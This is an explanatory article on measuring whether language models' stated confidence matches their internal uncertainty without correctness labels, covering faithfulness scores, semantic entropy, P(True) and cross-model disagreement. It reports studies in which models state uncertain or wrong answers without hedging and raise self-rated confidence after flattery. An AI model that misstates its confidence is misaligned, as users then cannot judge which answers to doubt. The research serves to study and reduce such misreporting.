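# Matching a Language Model's Stated Confidence to Its Internal Uncertainty Without Correctness Labels

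## What it means to match stated confidence to internal uncertainty

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can express more or less confidence in the same answer. "It was 1955" sounds surer than "I think it was 1955". A model's *stated confidence* is how sure it says it is, either as a number or through its wording. Its *internal uncertainty*, which some researchers call intrinsic uncertainty, is how unsure it is according to other signs: the probabilities it gives to words, the answers it gives when someone repeats the question, and the numbers inside the network as it writes (its hidden states). The two can differ, and making them match is a separate task from making the answers correct.

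The trivia question "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" shows the difference. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster". The correct answer is "The Kentuckian", according to TriviaQA, the collection of quiz questions that included this one.

Taparia and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the error and don't settle between them. One is that "first movie" is ambiguous, since it could mean Matthau's first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. The other is that the model lacks the fact or has a garbled version of it. Either way, a user who doubted the answer and asked again would have got "The Gangster" again, and would probably have become more convinced. Such a case is a *confident error*, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high internal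 confidence, so repeating the question doesn't expose it.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which sorts its input into a fixed list of labels. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, its confidence in each label can be read directly from its output. Confidence in an answer is harder to read from a language model, because the model produces a new distribution over tokens at every step and its possible answers can't all be listed in advance.

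The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = p(t_1 \mid \text{question}) \times p(t_2 \mid \text{question}, t_1) \times \dots$$

If the three tokens of "The Gangster" had probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.99, the string would have a probability of about 0.62. But "It was The Gangster" gives the same answer and has its own, smaller probability. So the probability of one string understates the total probability the model assigns to the answer.

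Sampling gets around this. A program can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), which gives the same text on every run, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If we ask the question ten times with random draws and group the replies that mean the same thing, the share in each group estimates the model's probability for that answer. The estimate is rough, since nine matching replies out of ten are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

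Greedy decoding can hide a model's uncertainty, as another TriviaQA question shows. Asked who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons of *The Addams Family*, the same Gemma model always gave the correct "John Astin" under greedy decoding, but sometimes gave "Ted Cassidy" with random draws. Across the models they tried, Taparia and colleagues found that random draws were much better than deterministic decoding at revealing which answers were likely to be wrong. But the same model's answers vary more at a higher temperature, so a measure of internal uncertainty means little without the sampling settings that produced it.

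Training also affects both a model's probabilities and how it expresses confidence. A *base model* is a model after its first training on text. That training penalises it for giving a low probability to the word that actually came next, which tends to make its probabilities track how often one continuation follows another. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, typically on examples of good replies and with rewards for replies that human or automated graders score highly. The result is a *post-trained model*. These rewards favour putting more and more probability on the highest-scoring reply, even where the original text was divided between several continuations, so the assistant's probabilities can come to reflect what it tends to say rather than how likely a claim is to be true. The assistant also learns to use phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", but nothing ensures that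 they match its probabilities unless the developer trains for that specifically.

### Calibration to the facts and calibration to the model

A *correctness label* is a record, from outside the model, of whether an answer is right. TriviaQA's label for the answer to the Matthau question is "wrong".

With enough labels, one can check *factual calibration*: agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. In symbols, where $c$ is the confidence attached to an answer,

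$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer given at 80% confidence can be right or wrong without showing that the 80% was mistaken. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then answers 40 more at 50% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

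A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help a user decide which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the standard example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no *discrimination*, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

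The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect score gets 1, and a model that always says 60% gets 0.5, no better than guessing. A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, a model that says 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its average confidence is 98.5% and its accuracy is only 50%.

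Real scores are well below that. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. That share drops below 5% only at around 0.95, which no method they know of reaches on such questions. They therefore prefer that models *hedge*, which means giving an answer while marking it as uncertain, because users then still get the right answers.

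Yona and colleagues argue that a model's hedges should reflect its own internal state. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. This is *faithful calibration*, agreement between stated confidence and internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. A model that states 90% confidence in an answer it would repeat nine times in ten is faithful even if the answer is false.

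The two trivia questions show that an answer's faithfulness is separate from its correctness. If Gemma states flatly that Matthau's first movie was "The Gangster", the answer is wrong but faithful, because Gemma would give it every time. Stating flatly that John Astin voiced Gomez is correct but unfaithful, since Gemma's answers to that question vary under sampling and the flat wording doesn't reflect this. The model that always gives 60% as its confidence would be faithful only if it would repeat each of its answers about six times in ten, which seems unlikely for any real model.

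Faithful calibration depends only on the model, so it is achievable in principle even if nobody finds a way to tell a model's true beliefs from its false ones. It also applies to each answer, whereas factual calibration can hold on average while individual hedges are meaningless. Yona and colleagues accept that confident errors will remain, which they call "honest mistakes" and leave to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

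Nearly every reader who sees "90% sure" takes it as the chance that the answer is right, not as a forecast of what the model would say on another run. Faithful calibration therefore helps readers only to the extent that internal uncertainty tracks error, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Taparia and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by how much the answers varied when they reworded the question and when they sampled repeatedly. Variation was strongly related to error. When both kinds of variation were high, 83% of answers were wrong, but even when both were low, 17% were wrong.

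On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the signal from repeated sampling gave an AUROC of 0.383 for the same Gemma model, which is worse than guessing. This figure may be unreliable because the experimenters counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, a test better suited to short answers like film titles than to worked solutions. But their interpretation, that models can follow a wrong line of reasoning with full confidence, fits the Matthau example.

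### When nobody has the answer key

ECE and AUROC both depend on which answers are right, so computing either requires correctness labels. Researchers use quiz questions largely because they come with these labels. Yona and colleagues restrict their argument to short factual questions with a clear answer. They exclude long-form writing, real ambiguity and contested claims, which make up much of what people ask of an assistant.

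Open-ended answers are the most common obstacle to labeling correctness. A summary or a piece of advice has no single reference answer to compare it with, and it may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. On disputed questions, plenty of people will supply labels, but the labels conflict. With private data, such as a firm's contracts or a patient's records, the correct answer may be on file, but the person testing the model has no right to see it. A forecast can be labeled once the outcome is known, but often the user has acted on it by then.

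Some work is also impossible for people to check, or takes so much effort to check that it defeats the purpose of asking a model. A long legal analysis, for example, may take an expert as long to verify as to write. Yona and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models improve, because more sophisticated outputs are harder for users to verify independently. For that reason, they call honest communication of uncertainty "a safety requirement".

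In all of these cases, anyone who can run the model can still ask it the question twenty times, compare the replies with the confidence it stated, and find out whether it overstated its own consistency. They cannot find out how often the model is right, because the replies would be the same whether or not "The Gangster" was the correct answer. Any conclusion about accuracy requires an assumption, such as that the relation between inconsistency and error on quiz questions also holds for contracts. Such an assumption is sometimes reasonable, but they cannot tell when from the replies alone.

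### What developers ask for, and three scores

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this goal into their published rules. OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it now organises its description of how its models should behave around five values. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should respond to ambiguous requests by covering the possible readings or seeking clarification. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask for both kinds of calibration from Anthropic's models: the model's uncertainty should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and it should not convey a belief "with more or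 less confidence than it actually has".

Neither rule includes a way to measure whether a model follows it, and a single number for uncertainty is of limited help. Taparia and colleagues point out that such a number can be used to rank answers and can help decide when to abstain, but it doesn't show why the model is unsure, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the model is missing a fact, it needs to look something up, but if the question has two readings, it needs to ask which one the user meant.

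Three scores, all computable without correctness labels, separate some of these reasons. *Estimated error* is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong. *Susceptibility* is how much the model's distribution over answers changes, on average, when someone adds context to the question, such as a sentence that mentions "The Kentuckian". *Ambiguity* is the part of the spread in answers that comes from the question having more than one reading, as "first movie" does.

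## How closely stated confidence follows internal uncertainty

Researchers can put a number on faithful calibration, one response at a time. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the measure that later studies build on. It compares two quantities for each claim in a response: its *decisiveness* $d$, which is how sure the sentence sounds to a reader, and the model's internal confidence $c$ in it. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is one minus the average gap:

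$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

Suppose a response has three sentences with one claim each. The first two sound nearly certain (0.95) and the third sounds tentative (0.6), while the model's internal confidence in them is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.05, 0.55 and 0, which average 0.2, so the response still scores 0.8 despite one badly overstated claim. Nearly all of the loss comes from the second sentence, which sounds as sure as the first even though the model would contradict it more often than not.

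Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the claim from its wording alone. In practice, a second language model estimates this probability, given examples of how people rate common hedges. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, checked their judge model against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.88 on short texts.

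To measure internal confidence, the tester samples more responses to the same question and calculates the share that don't contradict the claim. If the claim is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, then "August 4, 1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" both agree with it. If four samples in ten give another year, the confidence is 0.6. A sample that never mentions the claim also counts as not contradicting it, so this method can overstate the model's confidence in incidental details of a long answer.

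### From one response to a dataset

Averaging faithfulness over many responses would overstate how well a model's wording tracks its confidence if that confidence is usually high. For example, a model might have an internal confidence of 0.95 on nine answers in ten and 0.2 on the rest, but word every answer with full decisiveness. Its average faithfulness would be 0.875, even though its wording doesn't change with its confidence.

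Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG), which averages faithfulness within equal-width bands of internal confidence, then averages the bands with equal weight. With ten bands, fully decisive wording scores about 0.95 in the top band, about 0.05 in the bottom band, and 0.5 overall.

Yona and colleagues say that any wording independent of the model's confidence has a cMFG of 0.5. This holds only for constant wording at one of the extremes, a decisiveness of 0 or 1. A model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would have an average gap of 0.25 and a cMFG of 0.75, though its hedges would be just as uninformative. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean that a model has learned when to hedge, or only that it now hedges everything a little. Distinguishing the two requires a second measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

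Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that models given no special instructions scored close to 0.5 on cMFG, because they never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. When prompts asked for hedges, the models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated uncertain ones flatly. A year later, *MetaFaith* (2025) reported the same default, with decisiveness near 1.0 even for very uncertain answers, but found that asking for uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2.

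### Why the match should be attainable

Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a more tractable goal than eliminating errors. No finite set of parameters can capture all of the world, but matching a model's words to its internal state is "a fully observable, closed-loop problem". If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.6, it only has to detect that value and choose a suitable hedge, whether or not 0.6 is accurate. Because the signal can be computed from the weights, they expect that better architectures, data and training could teach models to do this, and no step requires a correctness label.

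The argument is sound about labels but less secure about whether the model can detect the signal. An outside program can compute internal confidence by sampling ten replies, but a model writing one reply has no access to the other nine. Its hidden states would have to contain a usable summary of what those replies would be, and whether they do can only be settled by experiment. Yona and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a model might learn a shortcut such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its hedges could then look faithful in a test without depending on its internal state.

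Testers can also choose from more than one internal signal, and a faithfulness score has every flaw of the signal they choose. If they measure uncertainty by repeated sampling, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and states without hedging, such as "The Gangster", gets a perfect score. Raising the sampling temperature can also change a response's score even if its wording stays the same.

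### Stated scores in thirty models

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated and internal confidence using numerical ratings instead of hedges. They had 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions from ten tasks and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. For the eight tasks with fixed options, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, the internal signal was the probability of the chosen option. For the two tasks with free answers, it was *semantic entropy*, which measures the spread of repeated answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

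On the fixed-option tasks, the correlation between stated and internal confidence from one question to the next averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Either number therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Results on the free-answer tasks were more mixed. The post-trained LLaMA and Mistral models reached correlations between 0.15 and 0.59 on TriviaQA, but only about 0 to 0.25 on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. The correlation is not always negligible, then, but a good result on trivia is weak evidence about other tasks. The models are also small by current standards.

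Whether stated confidence follows internal confidence more closely in base or post-trained models depends on how the data are averaged. Zhang and colleagues first averaged each kind of confidence within each combination of task, model and prompt. Across those averages, stated and internal confidence correlated at 0.26 for base models and at about 0 for post-trained ones. Question by question, the correlation was higher for post-trained models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

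These results are compatible. Post-trained models tend to have internal probabilities near 1 and stated scores near the top of the scale, so the two averages hardly move together from one setting to the next, but small differences between questions can remain. The question-level figure is the relevant one for deciding when to hedge, and it doesn't show that post-training eliminates the relationship between internal probabilities and stated scores.

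Post-trained models did overstate their confidence more than base models. Their stated confidence was further from their internal confidence and had an ECE of 0.287, against 0.191 for base models. By contrast, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found in 23 models from five families that post-training generally improved the calibration of stated confidence and worsened that of internal signals. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues showed base models two worked examples with middling confidence scores, such as 5 and 6, which may have lowered the scores they gave.

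Stated scores also change in response to text that has no bearing on the answer. In a test on three models, praise placed before the question raised the average score from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered the scores' correlation with internal confidence from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks also raised the average score. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to report the probabilities from their final layer, neither the scores nor the correlation changed significantly, so even if the models can read those probabilities, asking them to do so is not enough.

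### Association, closeness and calibration

Zhang and colleagues report three kinds of agreement because each can be good while the others are poor. If a model's internal confidence in three answers is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and it states 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the order is right and the correlation (association) is perfect, but every number is 0.3 too high. If it states 0.6 each time, it is off by only 0.07 on average (closeness), but it gives its least certain and most certain answers the same number.

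Calibration to the facts is a third property, and the only one of the three that requires correctness labels to check. If answers like these three answers are right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, the first model's stated numbers are perfectly calibrated and the internal numbers are too low.

Across models and tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that more varied stated scores went with higher correlation but also with larger gaps. A model that almost always gives a score of 9 can't convey differences between answers. The standard deviation of stated scores fell from 1.23 points in the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in that of Qwen3, and the correlation for the Qwen family fell from 0.34 to 0.22 between those versions. Spreading the scores out again would allow them to reflect differences in internal uncertainty, but wouldn't guarantee that they do.

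Faithfulness and cMFG both measure closeness, which is why uniform, middling hedges do so well on them.

### Whether "I think" has a stable meaning

Most users see a model's confidence expressed in phrases rather than numerical scores. A model might say "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", but a reader could still learn what the model's "perhaps" means if the model always used it at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this weaker kind of consistency. They define a phrase's *marker internal confidence* as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase. If a model writes "I think" in 40 sentences and its internal confidence in them averages 0.7, then the marker internal confidence of "I think" is 0.7 for that model on that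 task.

They computed these values for 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 11 datasets. They kept phrases that a model used at least ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Within a task, values from one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on another set with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the second set came from a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

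The errors within a task are low partly because a model's phrases all stand for similar levels of confidence. The standard deviation of their values within a dataset was only 8% to 29% of the mean. When the values are this close together, confidence is easy to predict, and a reader learns little from the choice of phrase. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction error and also tied for the narrowest spread.

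The order of the phrases was more stable across tasks, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. Much of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Larger models generally used their phrases more consistently but distinguished less between them.

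A developer could still use repeated samples, without correctness labels, to build a table that maps a model's phrases to its internal confidence. The developer would have to rebuild the table for each kind of task, and for many models it would distinguish little more than hedged sentences from unhedged ones.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long series of steps, called a trace, before their final answer. Readers may take the wording of those steps as evidence of how carefully the model thought. Gani and colleagues scored the faithfulness of each step and measured internal confidence in three ways on the same traces. The first method averages token probabilities. The second weights them using the model's hidden states and carries confidence forward from earlier steps. The third restarts the model from just before a step, draws ten continuations and counts how many are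 consistent with the original.

The table gives their averages for two models over five sets of questions, ranging from legal tasks to olympiad mathematics. The models are DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on a larger one's traces, and QwQ-32B. The last column gives the correlation between a step's decisiveness and the model's internal confidence in it, averaged over models, tasks and prompts.

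| Internal signal | Faithfulness, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Faithfulness, QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B scores as more faithful than QwQ-32B on the first two signals, but less faithful on the last. This is the clearest evidence against treating a model's internal confidence as a single quantity. The scale of a signal is also partly a choice. The token-probability measure has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by eight and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change the gaps and therefore the faithfulness scores.

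They describe the models' faithfulness as moderate, but the scores are hard to interpret on their own. Because confidence in these traces often falls in a narrow range, they use a version of cMFG that averages only over the range each model uses. If that range were 0.6 to 0.9, a model whose wording always conveyed 0.75 confidence would score about 0.93. The correlations are more informative, and two of the three are weak.

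Training a model to reason made its stated confidence match its internal confidence less closely. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary post-trained models with versions further trained on math and science traces. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence as measured by the hidden-state method rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The further-trained version wrote more self-questioning and corrections but did not become less confident internally.

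Yona and colleagues support their argument by citing other studies in which reasoning models were better at expressing their confidence. The two findings may concern different things, since a step such as "wait, let me check that" can prompt useful checking without reporting doubt. A judge that scores only the wording will count such a step as doubt whether or not it reports any.

### Wrong answers and missing information

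Users need hedges mainly to warn them that an answer may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested the hedges that five open models produce unprompted, using 142 factual questions with known answers. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so most wrong answers had no hedge. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

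This test compared wording with correctness, so it needed labels and doesn't directly measure faithfulness. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, and the researchers dropped a planned test of whether answers stayed the same when repeated. The models may have been confident in some of the unhedged errors, and a faithful model would also state those without hedging. The unhedged category is also broad, because the rubric put words like "likely" in a middle level that didn't count as hedged.

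The more useful finding for work without labels comes from incomplete questions. Sadi and colleagues wrote a second version of each question that left out who or what it was about, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

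The model's wording gave little sign of the extra risk. It hedged in 27.3% of its wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of its wrong answers to the full ones, a difference well within chance. It stated which person or thing it had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 5.7% of all its answers to the incomplete questions.

Matching a model's stated confidence to how often its repeated answers agree wouldn't necessarily fix this. If the model guesses the same chief every time, its measured confidence is high, and a reply without hedging counts as faithful. Yet anyone can tell from the question alone, without knowing the right answer, that the reply is a guess.

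### How readers interpret hedges

Measuring decisiveness requires assuming that a sentence sounds about equally confident to everyone. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese judge hedged answers written by a language model. The study used 80 answers in each language, ranging from barely confident to very confident. Ten readers per language gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct.

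Readers gave each phrase a range of values, with an average width of 0.22 in Italian, 0.23 in English and 0.29 in Hindi. Readers of the same language also disagreed, sometimes giving ranges that didn't overlap. The published spread probably understates this disagreement, because the researchers excluded readers who gave low values to the most confident phrases or high values to the least confident ones. That removed three of the ten Hindi readers and none of the English ones. Some of those excluded may have been careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently.

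Ratings differed most between languages at the two ends of the scale. Italian and Hindi readers gave higher values to the least confident phrases than readers of the other languages did, and Japanese readers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Each language had seven to ten readers and different phrases, so it is unclear whether these differences come from the readers or the phrases. Still, the results suggest that an English-trained judge could misjudge how confident a Japanese or Italian answer sounds.

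These wide ranges also limit how precise a faithfulness score can be. If an English reader takes a hedge to mean anything from 0.39 to 0.61, the average bounds in the study, they can't tell from the hedge whether a model's internal confidence is 0.45 or 0.55.

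## Estimating the chance of error without correctness labels

A useful *estimated error* needs discrimination, so that wrong answers rank above right ones, and calibration, so that about 30% of the answers scored 0.3 are wrong. Token probabilities, repeated samples, self-assessment and comparison with other models can all produce a ranking. Calibrating the scores is harder without labels, and several recent methods take the scale from the base model.

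### The probability of the words

The cheapest estimator uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. Their product, the probability of the whole string, shrinks with every token, so a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one even if the model is equally sure of both. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, correct for this by taking the geometric mean over the answer's $n$ tokens:

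$$\text{estimated error} = 1 - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/n}$$

If the three tokens of "The Gangster" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.99, the estimated error is 0.15, compared with 0.38 using the plain product. But the correction is also flawed, because five tokens of preamble before the title, each with a probability close to 1, would lower the estimated error to 0.06 without making the model any more certain of the film.

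This estimator needs only one answer, but it also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't return. Tao and colleagues compared it with two estimators that need only text, using 80 models and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. One was a number the model gave for its own uncertainty, and the other was a judge model's reading of the hedges in its answer. The hedges gave the best calibration and ranking. They did much better than in Sadi and colleagues' test of unprompted hedges, perhaps because Tao and colleagues' prompt asked for them. The good ranking among the smallest models was partly an artefact. These models often ignored the instructions, and the judge scored those replies, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

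### Repeated answers, grouped by meaning

Semantic entropy estimates uncertainty from several answers to the same question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made it a standard method for detecting made-up answers. A program samples several answers, and a smaller language model compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The program then computes the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers.

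Suppose ten answers to the question about who voiced Gomez split 7, 2 and 1 between John Astin, Ted Cassidy and a third actor. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

Ten matching answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30. The measure depends on the minority answers as well as the most common one, so a 7–3 split gives 0.61 and a 7–1–1–1 split gives 0.94.

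Entropy can exceed 1, so an entropy of 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of error. It can be scaled to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the largest value possible for ten samples, which gives 0.35, or for three groups, which gives 0.73. A simpler method is to subtract the largest group's share from one, which gives 0.3. All three are reasonable ways to score the same ten answers, and we can't tell from the answers alone which score is closest to the true error rate.

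The version that counts answers needs only text, so *SENECA*, a 2026 paper on estimating entropy from few samples, classes it as a "black-box" method. It classes the version that weights each group by its token probabilities as "grey-box". Small samples tend to make the count too low because rare answers don't appear. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from about 60% of sets of ten samples.

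Drawing ten samples takes ten times as much compute as drawing one, but fewer can be enough. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts and computed the entropy of the final result, which was a number, an option letter or whether the reply obeyed a formatting rule. The AUROC for predicting errors from entropy was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 0.64 for GPT-4o, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.51 to 0.77) because the model made few errors. The AUROC varied more across tasks than across models. It was 0.96 on formatting rules but only 0.68 on math word problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

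### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). After the model answers, the tester shows it the answer in a second prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The probability the model assigns to the word "True", called P(True), is its confidence, and 1 − P(True) is the estimated chance of error. This requires one short extra query and access to token probabilities.

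P(True) shows the model a single answer with nothing to compare it to. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiple-choice question instead. It samples eight more answers, groups them by meaning, lists one answer from each group along with "None of the above", and reads the probability the model gives its original answer. Without the grouping, two wordings of the same answer would split the probability between them.

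They tested seven models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.80 on Natural Questions. The multiple-choice version had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.82 to 0.85 on Natural Questions. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, withholding doubtful answers would discard few correct ones at an AUROC of 0.95. The multiple-choice version came close to that on TriviaQA but fell well short on Natural Questions. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the test were also base models, so assistants may do worse.

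Cao and colleagues measured scale as well as ranking, using the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. On Natural Questions, their method scored 0.16 to 0.18. P(True) and semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 both scored 0.19 to about 0.25. The probability of the whole string scored 0.25 to 0.35, so a constant 50% would have been better for most of the models.

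### Disagreement between models

More samples from the same model won't expose a confident error, but samples from another model might. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare answers by a similarity score $s$ that is close to 1 for answers with the same meaning. They compute

$$A = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ among the model's own answers}$$

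$$T = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between its answers and the other models' answers}$$

They call $A$ aleatoric uncertainty, $T$ total uncertainty and the difference $T - A$ epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether this was the right model to ask. Suppose a model always answers "The Gangster", one of four other models agrees, and the other three name different films. If matching answers have similarity 1 and mismatched answers have similarity 0, $A$ is 0 because the model's own answers all match, and $T$ is 0.75 because three of the four other models disagree with it.

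The method needs only text, but it requires running several models. With private data, that means hosting them or sending the same records to several companies. The method doesn't have to use more samples than sampling from a single model. Hamidieh and colleagues compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten datasets. On average, $T$ had a higher AUROC than $A$ on every dataset. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and small on school math problems. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

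Disagreement ($T - A$) works best when combined with a model's own inconsistency ($A$) into a total score ($T$). Among the 80% of TriviaQA answers with the lowest scores, 69.0% were right when the score was $A$, 61.8% when it was $T - A$, and 70.2% when it was $T$. But among the 5% of answers with the lowest $A$, pooled across datasets, wrong answers had clearly higher $T - A$ than right ones, so disagreement adds information where self-consistency is least informative.

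Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that choosing comparison models from different companies worked better than the more complex methods the team tried. Those models can still share errors, because companies train on overlapping text. Disagreement is also a weaker sign of error when a question has many good answers. Two summaries of an article can differ widely and both be accurate, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that the between-model score ranked summaries poorly.

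### Taking the scale from the base model

*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to correct the scale of a model's confidence when labels are available. It divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant, $\tau$, before converting the scores to probabilities. A $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even and so lowers the model's confidence. One chooses the $\tau$ that best fits a set of labelled answers.

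*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with the base model's probabilities. Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while the assistants built from them tend to be overconfident. Simply choosing the $\tau$ that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's on the same unlabelled questions makes the assistant underconfident.

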